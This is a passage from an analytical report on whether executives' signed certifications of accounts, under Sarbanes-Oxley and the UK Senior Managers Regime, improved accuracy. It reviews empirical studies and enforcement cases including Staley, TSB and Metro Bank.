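Prosecutors had also lost confidence. In 2009 a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns hedge-fund managers in the first big criminal trial of the financial crisis. A lawyer quoted in *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used* (2012) said the acquittals caused a lot of rethinking about whether the government could convince juries in complex financial cases. The article argues that leaving the certification charge unused encourages executives to ignore the rest of the Act. Steinberg and Steinberg call the SEC's restraint a deliberate policy choice.

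The SEC brought few certification cases after 2008, even though its standard of proof is lower than in criminal cases. This suggests that the difficulty of proving knowledge beyond reasonable doubt was not the only obstacle. Naked Capitalism describes one crisis-era settlement that did not address alleged section 302 violations by the chief executive and finance chief, and suggests that the SEC preferred to argue over how they had described risks than over accounting. Legal obstacles probably explain most of the shortage of criminal cases, but they explain the shortage of civil cases less well, and there the critics have a point when they blame a lack of will.

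### Losing the job

Boards can dismiss an executive without proving anything in court. In *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022) examined whether Sarbanes-Oxley made boards more willing to do so after a restatement. They use "certification effect" to mean the respectability a company can gain merely from being subject to a strict law, not the effect of an officer's signature. That respectability may protect the company's chief executive when something goes wrong.

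One study compared companies on either side of a fairly arbitrary threshold of $75 million in publicly held shares. Only companies below it were exempt, at first temporarily, from section 404, the yearly test of internal controls. The study took 84 companies with up to $150 million of such shares that had announced restatements between 1997 and 2006, and checked whether each replaced its chief executive within a year.

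| Chief executives replaced after a restatement | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from section 404 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Subject to section 404 | 6 of 27 (22%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |

After adjusting for size, profitability, press coverage and the severity of the restatement, Pozner and colleagues report that exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace the chief executive, while non-exempt companies became 26% less likely. They found no such change for finance chiefs, who have more to do with the accounts. They think exempt companies dismissed the chief executive as a visible gesture to restore trust, while non-exempt companies could point to the law that applied to them. The result disappeared when they moved the threshold to $60 million or $90 million, which suggests that the exemption itself mattered.

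The numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. One more dismissal among the six exempt companies before the Act would have doubled their rate to 33%. The raw dismissal rate at companies subject to section 404 hardly changed, so the 26% fall comes entirely from the statistical adjustment. The 45% appears to be the difference between the two groups' changes, in which case the exempt companies' own increase was only about 19 percentage points. The study also counts everything after July 2002 as "after the Act", although section 404 did not take effect for the larger companies until late 2004.

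The study also does not test the effect of personal certification, because the chief executives of both groups had to sign. It does suggest that dismissal is more common than punishment. After the Act, 16 of these 51 small companies replaced their chief executive within a year of a restatement, though some would have done so anyway. The SEC brought fewer than two dozen certification cases nationwide in five years.

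Pozner and colleagues warn against concluding that the Act protected chief executives in general. In an earlier study of a broader set of companies, they found that the Act made chief executives more likely to be replaced after a restatement, especially when the press paid attention. They also cite Burks (2010), who found that boards had shifted from dismissing chief executives to cutting their bonuses, and attributed the change to restatements becoming less serious.

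## Did company accounts become more accurate after Sarbanes-Oxley?

US company accounts probably became somewhat more accurate after 2002, but nobody has shown that executives' signatures were the reason. There is better evidence that the auditor's yearly test of internal controls helped. Among companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, researchers found that about two-thirds had reported at the time that the controls worked.

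### Too many changes at once

A comparison of company accounts before and after 2002 cannot isolate the effect of certification, because other things changed around the same time. Sarbanes-Oxley also raised the penalties for fraud, set up a new regulator for auditors (the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board) and stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. Audits of internal controls followed in late 2004. Arthur Andersen had also collapsed, the stock-market boom had ended, and executives had seen what happened at Enron and WorldCom. Many of them would have become more careful without any new law.

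The effect of making executives sign is hard to isolate because the requirement covered every company listed in the US from August 2002, which left no control group of similar companies whose executives did not sign. Coates and Srinivasan, who reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX After Ten Years* (2014), concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved but that research on what caused the improvement was weak.

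Order 4-460 comes closest to isolating the effect of an executive's signature, because in the summer of 2002 it made executives of large companies swear to accounts that the companies had mostly already published. But researchers have mainly used it to study share prices, which reflect what investors believed rather than whether the accounts were accurate. Congress also passed Sarbanes-Oxley that summer, which makes the order's effect harder to separate from the Act's.

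Another approach is to study quarterly reports. Auditors only review them, so an improvement in them is somewhat more likely to come from certification than from auditing. A third approach compares companies just above and just below the $75 million size threshold for section 404. It is good for measuring the effect of control audits but can't measure the effect of signatures, since officers on both sides have to sign.

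### Share prices in the summer of 2002

If investors had doubted a company's accounts, its shares should have risen when its executives swore that the accounts were accurate. To test this, researchers use the share's usual relationship with the market to estimate its expected return on the day of the oath. They then subtract that from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies that had to certify by 14 August. They found no significant abnormal returns for companies that certified or those that did not, and called certification a "non-event". According to Hirtle, they also found no unusual trading volume or volatility. Haslem's explanation to Yeager, in *FSU researcher*, was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad". That is plausible, because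 the troubles of the companies that failed to certify were already public.

Hirtle found a different result for banks. She studied 40 of the bank holding companies that the order covered, all of which certified on time. On the day a bank certified, its shares rose only 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, which could have been chance. But shares in the first two banks to certify, North Fork and Hibernia, gained more than 2% on 31 July, and shares in the banks that had not yet signed also rose that day, by about 0.45% to 0.75%. Hirtle reasoned that investors saw the first banks sign and concluded that the others would too. When she added each bank's gain on 31 July to its gain on its own certification day, the total was 0.85% to 1%.

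That total depends heavily on what happened on one day, and the simpler test had found little. But the result is more credible because her comparison group, the next 25 largest banks, which the order did not cover, had no significant gain on the same dates. The gains were also larger at banks with more risky loans or easily traded assets, which outsiders find hard to judge. A signature may reassure investors more when they have few other ways of checking a company's accounts, which could explain why Hirtle found an effect in banking when Bhattacharya and his co-authors found none across all industries.

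In *Taking the Oath*, Griffin and Lont (2003) examined whether the share prices of 645 companies moved more than usual, in either direction. They found larger movements around the SEC's order, the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley and the SEC's proposal to extend certification to all companies. Movements were also larger around certifications filed on 14 August, but not around those filed on other days. In a letter to the SEC that accompanied the paper, Griffin suggested that investors were uncertain, and possibly confused, about what the new rules would cost.

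They objected to the "non-event" finding for several reasons. Bhattacharya and his co-authors had included the days around certification in their estimate of normal volatility, which makes any unusual movement harder to see. They had not allowed for companies that announced their earnings at about the same time. And many of the companies they counted as failing to certify had only received an extension.

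These are fair objections, but Griffin and Lont's own result for 14 August has a weakness because they subtracted the market's return from each company's return without adjusting for how strongly each share usually moves with the market. The S&P 500 rose 4% that day, according to domain-b's *American CEOs swear to reassure investors* (2002). A share that usually moves one and a half times as much as the market would have gained 6%, and would seem to have moved an extra 2% without any news about the company. When Griffin and Lont allowed for movements common to each industry, the effect shrank by more than a quarter and became only marginally significant.

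*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that companies whose executives certified by 14 August did have positive abnormal returns on average. The returns were higher at companies that were under investigation, used Andersen as their auditor or recorded revenue aggressively. This fits Hirtle's finding, since investors had most reason to doubt those companies. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices also narrowed after certification, which suggests that traders worried less about what insiders knew.

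A later study, *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation* (Bai, Hu and Hsiao, 2022), also found a positive reaction, but its figures are hard to trust. It examined 833 companies and reported significant gains only for those that used the SEC's exact wording. Its standardised measure should average about zero, with a standard deviation of one, if certification had no effect. The reported average was 125, which no real share-price movement could produce, so it probably reflects an error of scale. The five companies that explained why they could not certify had a higher average than those with clean statements, and their result fell short of significance only because there were so few of them.

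The disagreement between these studies suggests that any effect on the average company was small. Investors may also learn little from mandatory signatures. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives had chosen to certify their accounts were less likely to inflate their earnings. An executive with something to hide can decline a voluntary certification, but once the law makes everyone sign, signing no longer distinguishes honest companies.

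In *The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley*, Engebretson and Meier (2011) surveyed accountants, internal auditors, financial analysts, bankers and accounting teachers. The teachers were the most positive about certification and the bankers the most sceptical. The bankers' doubts are notable because they rely partly on company accounts when deciding whether to lend, but a survey of opinions can't establish whether the accounts improved.

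### Profits without cash

Researchers measure accuracy more directly by looking at accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received or paid in cash. The $12 million Denver licence was an accrual because the software company recorded the revenue before the customer paid. Most accruals are legitimate, but they depend on judgment, which makes them a convenient way to inflate profits.

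Since nobody outside a company can see which accruals are false, researchers predict what a company's accruals should be and treat the rest as suspicious. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, used a common version of this method. For every industry and year, they estimated

accruals / assets = *a* × (1 / assets) + *b* × (change in revenue / assets) + *c* × (fixed assets / assets) + error

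where "assets" means total assets at the start of the year. They then predicted each company's normal accruals from the formula, leaving out revenue growth that came from unpaid bills because a company can easily fake it. The difference between actual and predicted accruals is the abnormal part. If a company reports $50 million in profit and $30 million in cash from its operations, it has $20 million in accruals. If the formula predicts $12 million, the abnormal accruals are $8 million.

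Cohen, Dey and Lys studied 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005. Abnormal accruals grew in the years leading up to the scandals, were especially large in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly from 2002. Most of the fall was in accruals that raised profits. After the Act, companies that only just avoided a loss, matched the previous year's profit or met analysts' forecasts also used fewer of these accruals than similar companies had before it.

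Abnormal accruals are a crude measure of manipulation. Before the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, the average size of these accruals, positive or negative, was 11% of a company's assets, which is far too much for manipulation alone. They examined the accounts of 12 companies with very high figures and found that more than half had made large write-offs or restructured. Some of the apparent manipulation around 2001 may therefore reflect write-offs and restructuring as the boom ended. Write-offs can't explain all of it, because they reduce profits, and the increase was larger in accruals that raised profits.

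Cohen, Dey and Lys acknowledge that they can't tell whether the Act or the publicity and prosecutions caused the improvement. They cite Lobo and Zhou (2006), who found that companies reported profits more cautiously after certification began, but that comparison can't separate these causes either.

*Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts* (Mastrolia, 2010) came closer to testing the effect of certification by looking at quarterly results. If analysts expect companies to earn 50 cents a share, honest results should fall a cent short about as often as they come in a cent above. If many companies report 50 or 51 cents and very few report 49, some have probably adjusted their figures. After certification began, companies became less likely to meet or narrowly beat forecasts in the second, third and fourth quarters.

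This is some of the better evidence for certification, but it still compares one period with another. Nervous finance chiefs might have stopped adjusting their results after WorldCom even if they hadn't had to certify them. It is also unclear why the first quarter did not improve.

After certification began, abnormal accruals in quarterly reports fell at companies that had manipulated their profits most but rose at those that had manipulated them least. The fall is consistent with certification restraining the worst offenders, but both changes could also be due to chance, because a company with an unusually high or low figure in one period will often have a more ordinary one in the next.

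After a 2013 Indian law made certification of annual accounts mandatory, companies seem to have stopped rounding up their annual profits, for example from 1.98 billion rupees to 2 billion. The same companies' quarterly profits, which officers did not have to certify, showed no such improvement. But the law also changed many other company rules, and auditors check annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of certification either.

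### True accounts of worse decisions

An executive can also raise profits without misstating anything. She can cut the research budget, offer customers large discounts to buy in December instead of January, or have the factory make more goods than the company needs. Accountants call this real earnings management because it changes the company's operations, not just its accounting.

Overproduction is the least obvious of these methods. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million a year and the company sells 100,000 machines. If the factory makes exactly 100,000, each machine carries $100 of fixed costs and the whole $10 million reduces this year's profit. If it makes 125,000, each carries $80. The company deducts $8 million for the machines it sold and includes the other $2 million in the value of its unsold stock. This year's profit is therefore $2 million higher, even though the company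 spent more money and sold no more machines.

Cohen, Dey and Lys found that real earnings management increased after 2002, while manipulation of accruals fell. They think companies switched to methods that auditors and regulators were less likely to question. In a survey they cite, 80% of executives said they would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project.

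If officers responded to certification by cutting research to meet targets instead of misstating results, the rule may have made accounts more accurate and companies worse run. An officer who makes such cuts can usually certify the accounts truthfully. This can happen because the law punishes false reports without reducing the pressure to report good results. Shareholders can at least partly see the cuts in the accounts.

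*Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) reports mixed success in reproducing the well-known finding that, after the Act, companies manipulated accruals less and real activities, such as research spending, more. It supports many of the original conclusions, but the two trends depended partly on which companies were studied and how the measures were defined. It also finds that the tendency to replace one method with the other was weaker after the Act, so the false accruals the Act prevented were not necessarily replaced by equal cuts in research.

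### Were the certifications themselves true?

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested whether companies' annual reports on their controls were accurate. They examined the original reports of companies that later restated their accounts and whose misstatements could be traced to weak controls. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness at the time. The rest had reported effective controls, generally with their auditor's agreement, and the share that disclosed a weakness fell over the years.

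The two-thirds of officers who reported no weakness may have honestly believed that their controls worked, since a weakness is much easier to recognise after it has caused a misstatement. The sample leaves out companies that fixed a weakness in time to avoid a restatement, so the 32.4% is a poor guide to how many weaknesses companies in general disclose. The figure does show that officers' assurances gave investors no warning in most of the cases where they needed one.

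Some companies also appear to have withheld weaknesses deliberately. Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they needed to raise money or paid their auditor a lot for other services. Honest mistakes alone would not easily explain why the need for money made such a difference. Companies that had recently changed their managers or auditor were more likely to disclose a weakness, perhaps because a new finance chief can blame it on her predecessor.

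Rice, Weber and Wu then studied what happened to companies that had not warned investors about weak controls. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* covers 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had warned investors about weak controls. Of the other 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak.

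Companies that had given a warning were about 6% more likely to face SEC action, 5% to 10% more likely to be sued by shareholders, and 15% to 26% more likely to replace their chief executive or finance chief within a year. These figures are adjusted for the size and length of the misstatement and for the fall in the share price. The result also held among cases with evidence of deliberate misstatement.

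The researchers' explanation is that an executive who has reported a weakness can't later claim to have been unaware of it. A signed disclosure therefore makes knowledge easier to prove, but mainly against executives who told the truth about their controls. An executive who certifies that the controls are effective can still say afterwards that she believed it. The researchers recommend punishing false statements about controls more often. Regulators could also be more lenient when an executive gives early warning of a weakness, as long as the company had started to fix it.

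### Restatements and hidden fraud

A restatement is the most direct sign that accounts were wrong, but the number of restatements is a misleading measure of accuracy because it rises both when companies make more mistakes and when they or their auditors look harder for old ones. US restatements rose after the Act and peaked in 2006, while large companies were getting used to control audits, then fell for several years. The information channel predicts this pattern. But most of those corrections came years after officers started signing, so control audits may explain them better than signatures do.

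In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) classified companies by the period in which their accounts were wrong rather than the date of the correction. In an average year, 13% of large US companies issued accounts that they later restated for reasons other than clerical error. That share rose between 1997 and 2005. By three measures of alleged fraud, between 1% and 4% of companies were committing a fraud that was later exposed. These figures instead peaked around 2000, so the decline began at about the time the boom ended and before the Act.

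All these figures leave out fraud that nobody discovered. To estimate it, Dyck and his co-authors used the basic rule of conditional probability:

*P*(fraud) = *P*(fraud and caught) / *P*(caught, given fraud)

Researchers can count the frauds that are caught but not all those committed. Arthur Andersen's collapse gave them a way to estimate the total. From the end of 2001, new auditors, journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices all examined Andersen's former clients closely. If fraud was found at, say, 3% of those clients and 1% of other companies, then normal scrutiny was catching at most a third of fraud.

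The actual estimate was also a third, with a range of 24% to 45%. It implies that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Fraud here means alleged fraud, because the companies settled before any court decided whether anyone had intended to deceive. The researchers also assume that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies before the collapse. Earlier comparisons of its clients with those of other auditors support this assumption, although Andersen audited both Enron and WorldCom. If its clients were more dishonest, there is less hidden fraud than the estimate suggests. *Fraud Power Laws* cites other research that puts the share of companies that misreport each year at 10% to 22%.

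Because so much fraud goes undetected, a law that reduces fraud could appear to increase it. Suppose 10% of companies commit fraud and investigators catch a third of them, so the public learns of fraud at 3.3% of companies. If a new law reduces fraud to 8% of companies and raises the detection rate to half, the public will learn of fraud at 4% of companies.

Dyck and his co-authors also calculated how much fraud Sarbanes-Oxley would have to prevent to be worth its cost. They estimated that fraud destroys about 16% of the value of a company that commits it, averaged across detected and undetected cases. With 10% of companies committing fraud, the yearly loss is 1.6% of the value of all US listed companies, or $254 billion in 2004. Complying with the Act cost about $19.9 billion a year, so the Act would pay for itself if it reduced the share of companies that commit fraud from 10% to about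 9%. That is a small reduction, but nobody knows whether the Act achieved it, and the calculation covers the whole Act, not just certification.

### What control audits added

Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared small companies on either side of the $75 million threshold. Those that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, meaning they were less inclined to overstate profits. Compliance also imposed substantial costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

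Officers in both groups signed, but a further test of the controls still made a difference. This suggests that signatures alone left a good deal of room for more careful reporting, at least in small companies.

Companies can try to stay below the threshold, so the comparison isn't quite a random experiment. Those that hold back from growing may differ from companies of similar size in other ways, including how carefully they keep their accounts. Weber and Yang (2016), in *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*, found that exempt companies that raised money became 19.1% less likely to issue shares and more likely to borrow. Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*, used this kind of avoidance to estimate compliance costs, since companies would go to more trouble to stay below the threshold if compliance were more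 expensive.

Most of the argument about section 404 concerns its cost to small companies. Early figures reproduced in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* put audit fees at $1.14 for every $100 of revenue at the smallest listed companies, compared with 13 cents at those worth more than $1 billion. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report for the House of Representatives, Congress's audit office (GAO) again found that large companies paid more but that compliance was a heavier burden for small ones. It also noted that companies find it hard to separate these costs from what they would spend on accounting anyway. According to Ho's *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*, Ann Wagner, who chairs a House subcommittee on capital markets, has asked whether the Act's most burdensome provisions still serve investors or just discourage companies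 from going public.

Exemptions also have a less visible cost, which falls on investors who rely on less thoroughly checked accounts. Whitehouse (2017) reported on a study that weighed the savings from exempting small companies against the losses and suggested that investors were no better off. Signatures are presumably much cheaper than control audits, but none of these estimates isolates the cost of signatures.

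The SEC's 2026 proposal to raise the threshold for control audits to $2 billion would allow a better test of whether signatures or audits make accounts more accurate, because officers of the newly exempt companies would still have to sign. If those companies then misstated their accounts more often than companies above $2 billion, that would suggest auditors had been preventing many misstatements. If misstatement rates did not change over several years, the case for relying on officers' signatures and management's own tests would be stronger than it is today.

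The table sets out how far the main studies can separate the effect of signatures from everything else.

| Study | Design | Finding | Bearing on signatures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem | Share prices of 688 companies, summer 2002 | No reaction to certification | Signatures told investors little that they did not already know |
| Hirtle | 40 banks under the order, compared with 25 others | Gains of 0.85% to 1% | Signatures may reassure investors when accounts are hard to judge |
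| Griffin and Lont | Size of price movements at 645 companies | Larger movements around key dates | Investors may have noticed; no evidence on accuracy |
| Chang and colleagues | Share prices of companies that certified by 14 August 2002 | Gains, larger at companies under suspicion | Some reassurance; no evidence on accuracy |
| Mastrolia | Quarterly results before and after certification | Fewer companies just met forecasts in three of four quarters | Fits an effect, but the scandals could also explain it |
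| Cohen, Dey and Lys | 8,157 companies, 1987 to 2005 | Less manipulation of accruals, more of real operations | Cannot separate signatures from other changes |
| Rice and Weber | Companies that restated because of weak controls | 32.4% had disclosed the weakness | Officers' assurances about controls were often wrong |
| Rice, Weber and Wu | 659 companies that restated | Those that had warned investors fared worse | Signed disclosures exposed candid executives more than silent ones |
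| Dyck and colleagues | Andersen's former clients, compared with other companies | Normal scrutiny catches about a third of fraud | None directly; counts of known fraud are a poor test of any reform |
| Iliev | Companies on either side of the $75 million threshold | Section 404 made earnings more conservative | Both groups signed, so testing controls added something that signatures had not |

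## Has the UK regime changed what managers tell regulators?

The UK regime has probably made some senior managers more careful, but there is little direct evidence that their statements to regulators have become more accurate. Regulators have punished very few managers for inaccurate statements. The best-known case concerned a letter about a chief executive's friendship with a sex offender, not a financial return. When a bank published a wrong capital figure, the FCA pursued its executives under the rules for listed companies rather than the Senior Managers Regime.

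### A letter the chief executive did not sign

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. He had spent most of his career at JPMorgan, where Jeffrey Epstein was a client of the private bank that Staley ran. Police arrested Epstein on sex-trafficking charges in July 2019, and newspapers wrote about his connection with Staley. On 15 August an FCA director phoned Barclays' chairman, Nigel Higgins, to ask how the bank had satisfied itself about the relationship.

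Barclays replied by letter on 8 October that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015", according to the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025). Both statements were wrong. Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and was in contact with him in the days before Barclays announced his appointment, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The FCA did not allege that Staley took part in Epstein's crimes or knew about them.

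Barclays' general counsel, Bob Hoyt, drafted the letter with help from Higgins, who sent it. Staley did not sign it, but two days before it was sent, Hoyt had emailed him the draft to check that he thought the language was "fair and accurate". They spoke for about five minutes the next day, and Staley approved the text with one small change to a different sentence. Hoyt's email worked much like a certification, because it made it hard for Staley to argue later that he had left the wording to a lawyer.

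The FCA decided in 2023 to fine and ban Staley. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which hears such cases afresh. To prove recklessness, the FCA had to show that, more likely than not, Staley knew the relevant facts, was aware the letter might mislead the FCA, and acted unreasonably in taking that risk. His lawyers accepted that taking the risk was unreasonable if he was aware of it.

Staley's main defence was that the FCA wanted to know only whether he had known of Epstein's crimes, and that the letter's wording was accurate in that context. He also said he took "contact" to mean meeting in person, and that he and Epstein had last met in April 2015. The tribunal rejected both arguments. Hoyt and Higgins had also understood the enquiry fairly narrowly, but realised they needed a full picture of the relationship to answer it. Staley was the only one of the three who knew the facts, and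 he had consistently played them down. The tribunal found that he knew both statements were inaccurate.

It then had to decide whether he saw the risk of misleading the FCA, which he denied. It inferred that he did, because the risk would have been obvious to any chief executive who knew that the statements were wrong and that his regulator had asked for them. He also had a motive. If he told Barclays the truth, the FCA would probably investigate, and he might lose his job.

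Staley knew that the statements were false and was reckless about whether they would mislead. He broke the conduct rules on integrity, openness with regulators and disclosure. The Upper Tribunal added that carelessness could have been enough to break the last two. Unlike Richard Scrushy's prosecutors, the FCA had to meet only the civil standard of proof and could rely on Staley's own emails.

The tribunal upheld Staley's ban from senior roles in finance but cut his fine from £1,812,800 to £1,107,306.92. The FCA had counted deferred shares as part of his pay, and Barclays cancelled them after the FCA announced its decision. The FCA objected that the cut would give executives a reason to contest cases instead of settling. This is a fair worry, but Staley's fine fell by about £705,000, while the two main share awards he lost were worth about £1.2 million each by the FCA's valuation method.

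The case is poor evidence that penalties deter. The FCA and PRA had already fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 for his response to a whistleblower's letter, and he approved the false statements about a year later. The FCA accepted Barclays' letter and made no further enquiries until November 2019, when JPMorgan reported that it had found relevant documents. The FCA then used its legal powers to obtain more than 1,200 emails. A large penalty has little effect on somebody who thinks that nobody will check, and the tribunal observed that Staley had had no reason to expect these emails to come out.

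The FCA also made its own case harder by failing to keep adequate records of its telephone calls with Higgins. The tribunal had to work out from patchy memories what the FCA had asked. If the FCA had put a precise question in writing, Staley would have had less room to argue about the letter's purpose.

### Relying on a supplier's word

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, used computer systems that belonged to Lloyds, its former owner. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer and the senior manager responsible for the move and for the contract with SABIS. He had previously run SABIS's Spanish company.

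TSB moved to the new platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, and online, mobile and telephone banking began to fail almost immediately. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fix them all until December.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) traces the assurances Abarca relied on. SABIS used 85 other suppliers and considered four of them critical. On 4 April it asked those four to confirm they were ready. Three had replied by 5 April, when SABIS wrote to Abarca that some tests were unfinished but that it expected no cause for concern. The fourth replied on 10 April. Most of these assurances came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. On 17 April Abarca gave TSB's board a written statement that SABIS was "prepared" for the move and that he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon". The board's papers did not include SABIS's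 letter.

TSB called Abarca's statement an attestation, but it went to the board, not to a regulator, so it was closer to a US sub-certification. It also had the usual weakness of sub-certification, because the board relied on Abarca, who relied on SABIS, which relied on its suppliers, and the caveats did not reach the board.

The PRA concluded that reasonable steps would have included the following:

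- **Reassessing SABIS.** TSB had already moved some services, including mobile banking and cash machines, and they had run into problems. Abarca should have made sure that TSB formally reconsidered whether SABIS could run the whole platform.
- **Checking the suppliers' assurances.** He should have found out whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it or had merely collected their replies.
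- **Asking again.** SABIS's letter was partly a forecast. He had almost two weeks before the final decision on 18 April to get confirmation that the outstanding work was finished.

None of this required Abarca to predict which system would fail. In October 2017 TSB's risk chief had also warned the board that the bank still could not understand all the risks in SABIS's services, including those from SABIS's suppliers.

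Abarca was concerned about the danger and had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017. The PRA did not find that he had been reckless or dishonest. He settled, so no tribunal has tested the PRA's view of what a reasonable chief information officer would have done.

The PRA set the fine at 15% of his annual pay of £777,357, which came to £116,600, and took off 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' pay. The two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

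Abarca had broken Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. The duty of responsibility sets almost the same test, so regulators may not have needed to use it. The law firm Macfarlanes notes in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* that the PRA criticised Abarca's own assurance to the board. It is not yet clear whether a regulator would punish a senior manager for what subordinates did.

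### Metro Bank's capital figure

Metro Bank made much the same mistake as the hypothetical bank whose capital return was wrong. It counted some commercial property loans at 50% of their value when the rules required 100%. On 24 October 2018 it told investors that its risk-weighted assets were £7,398 million and that its capital was 19.1% of that total. Its staff had already estimated that correcting the error would add £574 million to the total. That would have reduced the ratio to about 17.7%.

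Metro Bank's chief executive, Craig Donaldson, and finance chief, David Arden, both knew about the error. According to the Upper Tribunal's *Donaldson and Arden v FCA* (2025), they received an email and a presentation about it in August. KPMG and Deloitte both confirmed that the correct weight was 100%. On 12 September the two men took part in a meeting at which the bank told the PRA about the error. Six weeks later the bank gave investors the old figure without any warning, so the two executives had been more open with the PRA than with them. Metro published corrected figures in January 2019, and its share price fell by 39%.

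The FCA fined the bank £10,002,300 and decided to fine Donaldson £223,100 and Arden £134,600. It acted under the listing rules, which require a company to take reasonable care that its announcements are not misleading. The FCA can fine a director who was "knowingly concerned" in a breach. These rules suited the facts because investors had received the wrong figure. The FCA also complained that the two men had not given the audit committee and the board a chance to consider whether to publish the figure without qualification, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Upper Tribunal ruling in the case of Craig Donaldson and David Arden* (2025).

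The FCA accused both men only of negligence. This is compatible with "knowingly", because they could know that the figure was wrong and still be careless in judging whether the bank could publish it. Their lawyers argued that a director must have committed some personal wrongdoing, such as fraud or recklessness. The tribunal held that involvement and knowledge of the facts were enough, even if a director did not realise that the company was breaking the rules.

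Donaldson and Arden also said they had relied on advice from the law firm Linklaters. The Upper Tribunal accepted that legal advice can be a defence if the lawyers had complete and correct facts. But Arden had given the lawyer a misleading account of the problem, and nobody had shown the lawyer the draft announcement. The bank had asked whether it had to announce the error immediately, not whether it could publish a figure it knew to be wrong. Lehman's executives, by contrast, had a legal opinion on the transactions that critics later attacked.

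In June 2025 the tribunal upheld the findings against both men but reduced their fines by 25%, to £167,325 for Donaldson and £100,950 for Arden. The FCA issued the final notices in July, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal ruling in the case of Craig Donaldson and David Arden* (2025).

| | Staley | Abarca | Donaldson and Arden |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or unreliable statement | No close relationship with Epstein; no recent contact | Supplier was ready for the IT move | Risk-weighted assets of £7,398 million |
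| Who received it | FCA | TSB's board | Investors |
| Fault | Recklessness | Failure to take reasonable steps | Negligence, with knowledge of the facts |
| Rules used | Conduct rules | Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 | Listing rules |
| Final penalty | £1,107,307 and a ban | £81,620 | £167,325 and £100,950 |
| Time from statement to final notice | 5 years 9 months | 5 years | 6 years 9 months |

### Many investigations, few penalties

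On 27 April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people covered by the regime, according to figures it released under freedom of information law. Macfarlanes expected these to lead to more fines within one or two years. Few fines have been published since then, perhaps partly because cases are slow, as each of those above took at least five years.

The 2022 figure is a snapshot, so it does not give a success rate. Some investigations end because the manager did nothing wrong, and the FCA can act without imposing a fine. In January 2021, for example, it withdrew its approval of Mr Markou, the chief executive and only shareholder of a small financial firm. The Upper Tribunal held that the FCA had not shown that he lacked integrity, but the Court of Appeal largely overturned that decision, according to A&O Shearman's *Court of Appeal overturns Upper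 Tribunal decision* (2025).

The regime's two most distinctive powers have had no visible use. In 2026, ten years after the duty of responsibility took effect, HSF Kramer reported no cases under it. There is also no publicly known prosecution for causing a bank to fail, which is less surprising because few UK banks have failed since 2016 and the offence is hard to prove.

### Did behaviour or reporting improve?

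The most favourable evidence comes from the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, in which about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their supervisor and had just spent a lot of money on complying. There was no comparable survey from before 2016 and no comparison with firms outside the regime. Managers can also behave better in other ways, such as by keeping clearer records of decisions, without the bank's returns becoming more accurate.

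The Treasury received less favourable opinions when it called for evidence in 2023 and consulted on reforms in 2025. The consultation drew 58 responses, many of them from firms and trade associations that wanted cheaper rules. The Treasury concluded in 2026 that several of the statutory requirements did not further improve governance or conduct. Several respondents described the yearly certificate for junior staff as a formality, but a minority thought it reinforced accountability below senior managers.

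Firms therefore praised the regime to their supervisor and complained about it to the ministry that could relax it. They may have been sincere both times, since naming the person responsible for each area could be useful even if issuing thousands of certificates a year is not. Neither exercise measured whether firms gave regulators more accurate information.

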